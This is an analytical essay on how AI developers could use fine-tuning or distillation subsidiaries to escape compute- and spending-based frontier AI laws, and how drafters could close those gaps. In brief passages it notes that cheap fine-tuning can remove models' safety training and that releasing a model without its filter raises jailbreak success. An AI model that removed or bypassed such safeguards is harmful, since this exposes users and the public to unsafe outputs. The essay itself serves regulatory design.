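# Regulatory arbitrage through subsidiaries that fine-tune restricted AI models, and how to close it

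## What a fine-tuning subsidiary is and which rules it could escape

In regulatory arbitrage through a fine-tuning subsidiary, one company trains an AI model, and a second company, which the first one owns, trains it further and releases the result. A law on AI development has to define whom it binds, usually by what they have done (such as training a very large model) or by how large they are. The second company may fit neither description, even if the same managers direct both. This matters in practice because California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes those laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

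### Training, fine-tuning and distillation

In pre-training, a large AI model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a dataset that includes much of the internet. This produces a foundation model, a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines fine-tuning as further training after pre-training, typically on a much smaller dataset and often to draw out particular abilities. Like pre-training, fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

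Fine-tuning can change a model substantially for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The research also covered prompting and tool use, and most of the techniques it studied raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Researchers have undone models' safety training at low cost while leaving their abilities largely intact, and have found that fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken that training by accident.

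Post-training, which covers fine-tuning and newer methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), takes up a growing share of the computation used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that the standard view once put pre-training at roughly 99% of that computation. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20%. A group of companies that moved post-training into a subsidiary would therefore be moving a good part of what makes the finished model capable.

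In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The original model's weights don't change, and the result is a separate model that may be much smaller. A subsidiary could either fine-tune or distill its parent's model.

Lawmakers mostly measure this in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (such as a single multiplication) used to train a model. American laws repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 operations, though nobody has shown that danger begins there. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) write in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that such thresholds are used mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

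### Parents, subsidiaries and limited liability

A subsidiary is a company controlled by another company, its parent, usually through share ownership. The law treats the two as separate persons, each with its own contracts, assets and debts. "Affiliate" is a broader term. California's AI law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, so two subsidiaries of the same parent are also affiliates of each other.

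California counts a developer of frontier models as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The law's definitions do not include "control". That omission hardly matters for a wholly owned company, but it could matter a great deal for one in which a developer holds 40% of the shares, or holds none but supplies the money and the computers.

A subsidiary's separate legal personality normally gives its parent limited liability, so the parent can lose what it invested but is not liable for the subsidiary's debts or wrongs. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as a general principle of corporate law in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a dispute over who should pay to clean up a polluting facility. However, a court can pierce the corporate veil, or refuse to treat the companies as separate, for instance if an owner used the subsidiary to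 commit fraud. A parent can also be liable for its own actions. Lois Schiffer (1998), then in charge of the Justice Department's environment division, stressed on the day of the ruling that a parent may have to pay if it becomes involved in running the subsidiary's facility. It is still difficult to hold a parent liable for what its subsidiary did. Norton Rose Fulbright's *United States* (2021), a law firm's guide to liability for foreign subsidiaries, says that a claimant has to establish that the subsidiary is the parent's alter ego or agent.

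These doctrines determine who pays for harm. A regulatory duty can bind the parent, the subsidiary or both, depending first on how the statute describes them, and a legislature can write the statute to cover the whole corporate group.

### Three meanings of "restricted"

A model can be restricted in the sense that its developer owes legal duties, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents, even though customers may use it freely. A subsidiary might serve as a developer that owes fewer duties, or none.

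A model can also be "restricted" in the sense that a government or the model's maker limits who may use it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 to comply with a directive from the US Commerce Department, and restored it on July 1. Anthropic also limits access in China and Hong Kong under its own policy. A subsidiary is attractive under such limits because it may qualify as a customer even if its parent does not.

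Lastly, a rule or a company's public promise may restrict training itself, by forbidding a training run or delaying it until some condition is met. A subsidiary could then continue training the existing model while its parent complies with the literal wording of the rule or promise.

### What a separate company can change

Elizabeth Pollman, in *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), defines regulatory arbitrage as structuring activity to exploit gaps or differences in the law. Victor Fleischer, in an abstract reprinted by TaxProf Blog (2010), describes the gap more specifically as one between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. A fine-tuning subsidiary fits Fleischer's account closely, because one business pays for and profits from all of the training, while the law may treat that business as two.

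The simplest use of the second company is to avoid a law that applies only above a certain amount of computation or revenue. The group can split the total so that neither company reaches the threshold. An aggregation rule prevents this only if it adds up the quantity that the threshold measures. For example, a law that combines affiliates' revenue may still count their computation separately.

A group can also use the second company to shift a regulated role. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the "provider", broadly whoever develops a model and markets it under its own name, so which company is the provider depends on who develops the model and whose name is on the product. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists role-shifting among the ways around the Act. It compares this to Microsoft's argument under data protection law that schools, as controllers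 of their students' data, were responsible for informing the students about it.

A company could also use a subsidiary to benefit from rules that are more lenient toward those who modify other developers' models. Williams and colleagues define a "downstream developer" as any actor that modifies a foundation model that another actor developed, and a subsidiary meets that definition because it is a separate legal entity. But the usual reasons for leniency do not apply to it. Downstream developers are numerous and varied, and they include individuals and start-ups. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. Downstream developers may also know little about how the original developer built the model, whereas a subsidiary can have its parent's engineers, model weights and test results.

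Access works differently, because the customer, not the developer, has the subsidiary. The Atlantic Council cites reports that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. It compares this with the spyware trade, where the Israeli vendor QuaDream set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European buyers after export controls restricted it.

The remaining use of a subsidiary is to hold liability without the assets to meet it, so that injured people have a claim against a company that cannot pay. There is good evidence from outside AI that this changes behaviour. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling as a natural experiment. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts had held parents liable for clean-up costs if they controlled a subsidiary or were able to. The ruling ended that. Over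 the next five years, subsidiaries' plants in those regions increased their toxic ground emissions by about 5 to 9% relative to plants in regions where the narrower rule already applied. Pollution-reducing changes to production fell by 15 to 17%, output did not detectably change, and the effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries.

Weaker evidence points the same way. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that one extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and corporate groups with dirtier businesses may prefer more layers. Neither figure transfers to AI, because pollution leaves a site with a measurable clean-up bill and harm from a fine-tuned model may not.

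### Avoidance, evasion and the area between

Evasion means breaking the law, usually by concealment. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, gives the example of hiding cash offshore and not declaring it, which is a criminal offence. An AI developer would be evading the rules if it reported a false figure for its training compute, or if it did the fine-tuning itself but recorded it as a subsidiary's work.

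Avoidance is harder to define. In its neutral sense, it means openly arranging things so that a rule does not apply. Tax Policy Associates notes that the term has no single legal definition, and Nussim (2019), in the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, finds no clear definition in the academic literature either. In that literature, the word generally suggests something illegitimate. Still, some cases are clearly lawful, such as when a developer sets up a medical subsidiary because hospitals want a specialist supplier, and then finds that a threshold does not apply to it.

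Some writers call conduct between the two "avoision", a word that dates back at least to *Tax avoision* (1979), a collection of articles from the Institute of Economic Affairs in London. Yew and colleagues use it for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but goes against its intent, and that makes economic sense for the firm. In their example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

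The hard part of applying that test to a fine-tuning subsidiary is determining what the legislature intended. A legislature that deliberately exempted small fine-tuners meant to leave some of the gap open, but a court would have to decide whether it also meant to exempt a small company with a very large owner. Some legislatures settle this in advance with an anti-avoidance clause, under which courts disregard arrangements made to escape the law. Without such a clause, the outcome depends largely on whether the subsidiary has a business of its own or exists only on paper.

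### What is documented and what is hypothetical

The manoeuvre has been documented in AI only as a way to gain access, in the purchases by Chinese-owned subsidiaries. No US developer is known to have placed fine-tuning in a subsidiary to stay under a threshold, shed a regulated role, shield its assets or get round a promise not to train. Yew and colleagues likewise found little documentation of avoision under the EU Act in 2025, and relied on examples from other industries.

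The silence is weak evidence that nobody will try, because the laws are recent and a reorganisation inside a corporate group might leave few public traces. To explain why companies do not engage in more regulatory arbitrage, Pollman draws on Fleischer's list of constraints: the law itself, transaction costs, professional norms, ethics and politics. A developer would have to move staff, weights and contracts into the new company, and the move might provoke a stricter law if its purpose became known.

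### The worked example

A hypothetical example shows how different rules apply to the same facts. ParentCo has annual revenue of $2 billion and owns all of TuneCo, which has annual revenue of $10 million. ParentCo trains a base model, and TuneCo fine-tunes it and releases the result.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| ParentCo's training run (operations) | 2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |
| TuneCo's fine-tuning (operations) | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
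| Sum | 2.06 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| TuneCo's share of the sum | about 3% | about 18% |
| Company that passes 10^26 alone | ParentCo | neither |

In case A, ParentCo has crossed 10^26 operations on its own, so a law with that threshold can apply to it whatever TuneCo does. It is less clear whether the law covers the version that the public receives, because TuneCo released that version. TuneCo's own computation is 6% of the threshold, and its revenue is 2% of California's $500 million line. A rule that considered TuneCo alone would treat it as a small company doing a modest amount of training.

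Case B is harder for a legislator because neither company has trained past the threshold, but their combined total exceeds it. If the law counts each company's operations separately, neither has developed a frontier model, although a single company doing the same work would have. The group would not need an unusual training plan to do this, since TuneCo's 18% falls within the 10 to 20% that Ball and Ramakrishnan report for post-training.

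## Counting computation when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it

A threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to apply when one company trains one model from start to finish. The company can estimate the total before training begins and check it afterwards. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists this as one of the measure's main advantages. It is less clear how to apply the threshold when a second company continues the training.

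The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, without specifying who did the training. In case B, where ParentCo and TuneCo pass 10^26 only together, a regulator that counted each company's operations separately would find that neither exceeded the threshold. If the regulator instead added up all the operations used to train the model, whichever company ran them, the version that TuneCo releases would exceed it.

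Counting by model closes that gap but creates a new problem, because anyone who fine-tunes a model already over the threshold, including a student with a rented chip, then has a model over it too. An accounting rule therefore has to specify which operations count toward a model's total and which company must meet the duties when that total exceeds the threshold.

The question has become more pressing as post-training has come to account for a larger share of total training computation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws based on the scale of pre-training become less effective as developers find other ways to improve their models.

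### Four ways to gain capability below a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos, examines fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and inference. Case B is an example of the fine-tuning gap.

In model reuse, an existing model helps to train a new one. Distillation is one form. Others are kickstarting, in which trained agents give demonstrations to a student that may eventually outperform them, and reincarnation, in which a developer uses an earlier agent to speed up reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce the computation needed by up to a factor of ten. This estimate is rough, partly because they infer the reduction from the smaller size of the student models. In one distillation experiment that they plot, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less computation, a factor of 2.5.

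Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos collect studies that report computation savings of 20 to 76%, and suggest a lower threshold for expanded models of 5 × 10^25 operations or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^25.

Inference is the computation a model uses to answer a request. A developer can improve the answers by using more computation per request, for instance by generating many attempts and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference can substitute for about 100 times more training computation. They would count the excess inference towards the threshold, though they expect the technique to be less attractive than it sounds because it makes every request more expensive.

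A corporate group could divide any of this work between two companies, but some divisions are easier to trace. Fine-tuning and expansion continue from the same weights, so a regulator can add both companies' operations together for the one resulting model. Distillation produces a separate model, whose count starts at zero. Extra inference involves no training, and TuneCo could use it on a model it had never modified.

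### The 15% proposal and its derivation

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators count fine-tuning toward a model's total computation only if it exceeds 15% of the computation used to train the original, "in one instance or in the aggregate". California's vetoed SB 1047 instead used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the EU's guidelines use one third of the original computation.

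Pistillo and Villalobos prefer to count fine-tuning only above a cut-off, because most fine-tuning uses very little computation and much of it serves to align a model with human preferences. Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, far too many for a regulator to follow. To separate this ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that is only called fine-tuning, they look for the smallest amount of extra training that would detectably improve a model.

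Their yardstick is test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. They take their data from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. The derivation runs as follows:

1. The standard deviation of the loss is about 1%, so a fall of about 2% is needed for 95% confidence that a model has really improved.
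2. Loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.15. Multiplying compute by k multiplies loss by k^(-0.15).
3. A 2% fall means k^(-0.15) = 0.98, so k = 0.98^(-1/0.15) = 1.144.

The developer therefore needs 14.4% more computation, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the second step leaves something out. The Chinchilla paper fitted this formula to its training runs, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data:

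L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

If a developer increases N and D in the best proportion, the last two terms shrink together as compute grows, with an exponent of (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. The 1.69 stays constant because it represents the unpredictability of natural text, which training cannot remove.

This changes the answer considerably. For the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 of which is above the floor. Cutting the total loss by 2% means cutting that 0.25 by about 16%, which takes roughly three times the original computation, or about 2.6 times if the model's size stays fixed, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning. Adding 15% more computation would lower the total loss by only about 0.3%, well within the 1% variation that the derivation started from.

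The formula may also be unreliable for today's much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula does poorly at predicting the loss of large runs from small ones, and gets worse as the gap in scale widens.

The numerical example in *Defending Compute Thresholds* does not follow either. Pistillo and Villalobos write that, with a 15% cut-off, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the US threshold of 10^26. Adding 15% to such a model brings it to only about 1.7 × 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would take fine-tuning that used more than five times as many operations as the original training. The figure of 1.5 × 10^25 is probably 15% of the threshold, which is the amount of fine-tuning that would start to count for a model already at 10^26. A 15% addition can bring a model to the threshold only if the original training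 used at least 8.7 × 10^25 operations.

A cut-off can still be reasonable. A legislature could choose 15% because it is low enough to be cautious and high enough to spare hobbyists, but it could not defend the number as the point at which new capabilities begin.

### What reinforcement learning adds for the same computation

The Chinchilla formula, corrected for the floor, suggests that 15% is too strict. Experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that it is too lenient, since small amounts of this training have produced very large gains on some tasks.

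The best-documented case is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained an existing base model on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and science. The model produced 16 attempts at each problem, and the training rewarded correct answers in the right format. The training used 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours, at a rental cost of about $202,000. The model's average score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

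The gains were uneven. R1-Zero scored 88.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with the base model's 87.1%, but its score on a test of following instructions was 46.6%, down from the base model's 58.6%. These results are partly consistent with Pistillo and Villalobos's premise that fine-tuning rarely changes general abilities. However, a regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons may care more about one sharply improved ability than about the average.

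Whether this training would have counted under the 15% rule depends on which estimate is used. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3.75% of the computation used in pre-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, puts it at 20%. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because it starts from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed. A rule that depends on a ratio needs to prescribe how to measure both quantities.

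OpenAI's models appear to show a similar pattern. Epoch AI believes, but is not certain, that OpenAI built o1-high by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's original training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Part of that improvement came from letting the model reason for longer before answering, not from the additional training. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same computation on more pre-training would have changed the scores little.

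Khatri and colleagues studied the relationship more systematically, in experiments that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They describe the gain from reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here R0 is the model's success rate before the training and A is the ceiling the rate approaches. C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, Cmid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours. The fitted curve closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

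On such a curve, an extra 15% of computation improves performance a lot in the steep middle section and hardly at all near the ceiling. The formula does not include the computation used for pre-training, although this affects how good the starting model is. The ceiling also depends on the method. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer.

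There is also no settled formula yet for deriving a better percentage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-curve and a steady rise with the logarithm of computation both fit its training runs well, though they predict very different results for much longer training.

Training methods are also getting cheaper. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training a research agent, a model that searches for sources and writes reports. By giving the model more detailed feedback on each attempt, the developers reached competitive performance in 140 training steps, for about $1,700. The earlier system they compared it with took 1,900 steps and cost more than $30,000. If TuneCo adopted a similar improvement, it could get the same result with less computation, which would then be a much smaller share of what ParentCo used to train the original model.

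A percentage of computation is an even weaker guide to safety, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. The choice of post-training can matter a great deal. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in the company's own tests without an external filter, attempts to trick the models produced unsafe answers 36.4% of the time from V3 and 85.9% from R1. With the filter, both rates fell below 5%. A subsidiary that released the model without its parent's filter would remove that protection, however little computation it had used.

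### The 15% rule applied to ParentCo and TuneCo

In case A, TuneCo's fine-tuning uses only 3% as much computation as the original training, so the 15% rule excludes it. The model's total is over 10^26 with or without it. Whether the law covers TuneCo's version still depends on whether the original training computation counts when a different company fine-tunes the model. The 15% rule does not settle this, because Pistillo and Villalobos designed it to determine how much computation counts and did not address whether separate companies share a total.

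In case B, TuneCo's 2 × 10^25 operations are 22% of ParentCo's 9 × 10^25. (They are 18% of the combined total, but the rule uses the original as its base.) The fine-tuning therefore counts, and the model's total reaches 1.1 × 10^26. The rule covers the model, provided that the regulator may add one company's operations to another's. The statute would still have to specify whether ParentCo, TuneCo or both must then comply.

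The group could try to get back under the cut-off by doing slightly less fine-tuning. If TuneCo used 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or 14.4% of the original, the fine-tuning would not count, even though the combined total would be 1.03 × 10^26. A model that starts just below 10^26 could therefore end up almost 15% above it. A legislature might accept this limited overshoot to keep the rule simple.

It stops being limited if the group can repeat the step. ParentCo could set up several sister companies, each of which fine-tunes the model and passes it to the next. Suppose that each adds 15% of the computation already in the model it receives, so that none exceeds the cut-off:

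| Sister company | Operations added | Model's running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.35 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.55 × 10^25 | 1.19 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.79 × 10^25 | 1.37 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 2.05 × 10^25 | 1.57 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 2.36 × 10^25 | 1.81 × 10^26 |

After five rounds, the computation behind the model has doubled (1.15^5 = 2.01), but no company has done enough for its work to count. Measuring each 15% against ParentCo's original 9 × 10^25 would stop the compounding, but five rounds would still raise the total by 75%.

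The words "in the aggregate" in Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal would prevent this if they covered all fine-tuning of a model since its original training, whoever did it. Pistillo and Villalobos apply the phrase to training in several instalments and do not discuss separate companies, so a drafter would need to state that fine-tuning by different companies is added together. The rule would then already apply to the second company in the chain, because the first two additions together come to about 32% of the original training computation.

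Each company would also need to know how much computation the model's earlier developers had used. Within a corporate group, ParentCo can share its records, so a legislature could impose the duty on affiliates but not on outside developers.

### Which operations count, and the distillation loophole

Adding up the two companies' operations is only useful if both companies count the same things. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, advises developers to treat all arithmetic operations alike, whatever their precision. It would exclude recomputation, in which a developer repeats calculations to save memory, and accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

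Some of its other recommendations matter more for a corporate group. Developers would leave out of the count any versions and branches of a model that they later discard. They would count separately trained models separately unless they had also trained them together. If several variants of one foundation model exceeded a threshold, a developer would need to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

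There are sensible reasons for these exclusions: discarded experiments do not directly become part of the product, and testing every variant would be expensive. But the exclusions could cover a great deal of work. Denain and Wu's *R and D vs training compute* describes the final training run as the last step in a long process that includes experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. The more of this work a developer may leave out, the more it can gain by relabelling counted work as excluded work.

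The Forum's largest omission is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller student model on a teacher model's outputs. A full count would include the computation used to train the student, train the teacher and generate the teacher's outputs. Epoch AI notes that policies typically count only the student's training. The Forum's recommendations never mention teacher models, and under its approach to separately trained models, the teacher's computation would not enter the student's total. This distillation loophole lets a developer use any amount of computation on a teacher and report only the student's. The Forum excludes discarded branches because their information is not explicitly included in the final model. That reasoning suggests the teacher's computation should count, since a student consists largely of information from its teacher.

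DeepSeek ran an experiment that shows how much a teacher can contribute. The team took a base model with 32 billion parameters from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it in two ways. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The other learned from a set of 800,000 examples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. These are the scores that *DeepSeek-R1* reports:

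| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled version did better on every test, and DeepSeek concluded that smaller models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous computation and may still fall short of distilled ones. Counting only the student's computation would therefore leave out most of what made it succeed. Another Frontier Model Forum *Issue Brief* (2026), on adversarial distillation (copying a model for harmful purposes), warns that a student can reproduce the teacher's core capabilities without the teacher's safety measures.

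A standard designed to prevent gaming would count the teacher model's computation and define "developer" broadly enough to cover several legal entities working together. It would also count computation used to prepare data, train the model, build the software around it and test it, and a regulator would revise this list regularly as methods changed. However, counting safety testing would give a developer close to the threshold a reason to test less.

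Counting a teacher model's computation toward its students' totals also creates a problem. If the full amount counts, even a very small model distilled from a frontier model has a total above 10^26 operations.

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two alternatives to adding the totals together. A regulator could cover any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or could lower the threshold for distilled models tenfold, to 10^25. If TuneCo distilled ParentCo's model instead of fine-tuning it, with the same amounts of computation as before, each test would cover only one of the two cases, so a regulator would need both. In case A, the teacher is over 10^26, so the teacher test covers the student, but TuneCo's 6 × 10^24 operations are below the lowered threshold. In case B, the teacher test doesn't cover the student because ParentCo used only 9 × 10^25 operations, but TuneCo's 2 × 10^25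 exceeds the lowered threshold.

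## Regulating AI developers by their spending, and the precedents in banking and company law

The counting rules for fine-tuned and distilled models all depend on tracing operations to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a frontier AI law instead cover large AI developers, identified by their spending, which would make most of that tracing unnecessary. ParentCo would then owe duties for everything it trains, however it divides the work between models. But a corporate group can also divide its spending between companies.

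### The $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory text defines a "covered frontier developer" as an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means any activity intended to train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of abilities that match or surpass typical human cognition. The text is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computation, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

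They prefer this to a compute threshold partly because training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before answering, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations that California's SB 1047 would have set as the threshold for coverage.

Disputes over what counts as training compute could also multiply. If models come to learn continuously after release, for example, a legislature would have to decide whether using a model counts as training it. Each state could answer differently, so a model might count as frontier in one state but not in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit the ambiguity to stay just below the compute threshold, and regulators to respond by auditing training runs, which would be burdensome and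 make nobody safer.

A law could instead name dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for them, while the public depends on developers to find out what their models can do.

A law that regulates companies can cover risks that do not come from any single model. For example, a developer might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its internal safety systems. It might also hold a highly capable model with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, which together are more dangerous than either alone.

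The proposal's main advantage for fine-tuning is that nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report any major decision likely to add substantially to capability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model. If ParentCo did its own fine-tuning, it would have to report a dangerous new ability whether the work took 3% or 30% of the original computation, because no cut-off such as 15% would apply.

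Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Much of American financial law therefore regulates the institution. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do. They put the number of such companies in the United States at five to ten.

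Ball and Ramakrishnan seem most worried by the objection that dangerous capabilities may become cheap. Consequential training can cost far less than $1 billion, as it did for R1-Zero. They accept that if dangerous capabilities do become cheap, their approach might be inadequate on its own, and they say they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They still think it would be needed for the most advanced developers.

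### How $1.8 billion can fall below a $1 billion line

Suppose ParentCo's group spends $1.8 billion a year on covered research. If ParentCo does all of it, the law applies. But if ParentCo spends $600 million on pre-training, TuneCo spends $600 million on post-training, and another subsidiary spends $600 million on data and experiments, each company is $400 million below the threshold. The sample text refers to "an individual or entity" and has no provision for adding affiliates' spending together.

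TuneCo earns only $10 million a year, so ParentCo would have to supply the money. If ParentCo paid its two subsidiaries fees for research, a regulator could treat the fees as ParentCo's own research spending, which would bring its total back to $1.8 billion. If ParentCo instead bought new shares in them, it could argue that it had made an investment and that the subsidiaries had done the spending.

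The group could benefit from getting just one company below the spending threshold. If ParentCo spent $1.5 billion and TuneCo $300 million, ParentCo would be a covered developer but TuneCo would not. ParentCo would report on the models it trained, stored or deployed. If only TuneCo held the finished version, ParentCo could argue that its reports need not mention that version.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the splitting of expenses between companies. Their reply is that other areas of law have techniques for dealing with it, and that these would probably work better in AI because there are so few frontier developers that a bad-faith attempt would be obvious. They also describe the companies to be regulated as including, in some cases, "closely related groups of entities", so they would presumably accept a version of the text that covered a group. As drafted, though, the text leaves the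 work to four existing doctrines, which do different jobs:

| Doctrine | What a court or regulator does | What this usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing | Holds an owner responsible for its company's debts or acts | Who pays |
| Substantive consolidation | Pools the assets and debts of bankrupt affiliates | Who pays, and how much creditors recover |
| Integrated enterprise test | Treats several companies as one employer | Whether a law applies |
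| Control tests in banking | Brings a company with power over a bank under banking law | Whether a law applies |

### Veil piercing

The conditions for piercing the veil vary by state, but courts generally require that the owner dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no real existence of its own, and used that domination to commit fraud or a comparable wrong. Evidence includes mingled bank accounts, missing corporate records and too little capital for the business. The tests are notoriously vague, and *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991) quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1926 complaint that the subject was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor".

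Thompson collected about 1,600 reported American cases decided up to 1985. Courts pierced the corporate veil in 40% of them. When the claimant sought to reach a parent company through its subsidiary, the rate was 37% (142 of 386). Courts applying the law of Delaware, the most important state for company law, pierced it in none of 11 cases.

The reasons judges gave suggest how ParentCo might fare. Courts pierced in only 43% of the cases that mentioned shared directors, but in 81% of those that mentioned shared business activities, which ParentCo and TuneCo plainly have. Showing misrepresentation helped claimants most, with a success rate of 94%. But a group that openly reported its structure would have misled nobody, and judges refused to pierce in 361 of the 391 cases where they noted the absence of misrepresentation.

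Success rates seem to have fallen since then. *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, cites one study that found a 27% rate for 1996 to 2005 and another that found 32% for 1990 to 2008. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen's study of 30 years of cases, also reports a decline. None of these figures gives the odds for a new case, because the parties settle many disputes and courts leave many decisions unreported.

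Veil piercing may be less arbitrary than its reputation suggests. Gevurtz's *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?* examined more than 300 decisions in which courts pierced the veil. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or siphoned off the company's assets. This is reassuring for creditors, but it makes the doctrine a poor fit for a spending threshold, because TuneCo could have plenty of money, pay every bill on time and still exist to keep the group's spending below $1 billion.

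The best evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's view is that government plaintiffs won 126 of their 218 cases (58%) in Thompson's sample, often because a court was giving effect to the policy of a particular statute. Results varied widely by statute. Courts pierced the corporate veil in five of six environmental cases and 21 of 40 cases about general government regulation, but in only 41 of 133 tax cases. An AI regulator might therefore do better than an ordinary creditor, but a success rate near one-half is a weak basis for deciding whom a law covers.

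The Supreme Court also looked through a company to prevent evasion of a statute in *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944). Federal law could then require a failed bank's shareholders to pay an additional assessment. A holding company owned the shares of one such bank, and several thousand investors apparently owned the holding company. The Court made the investors pay. Thompson considers the case special because it rested on a banking statute that has since changed. The case also settled who owed money after a bank had failed, which is easier than deciding in advance who must publish a safety framework.

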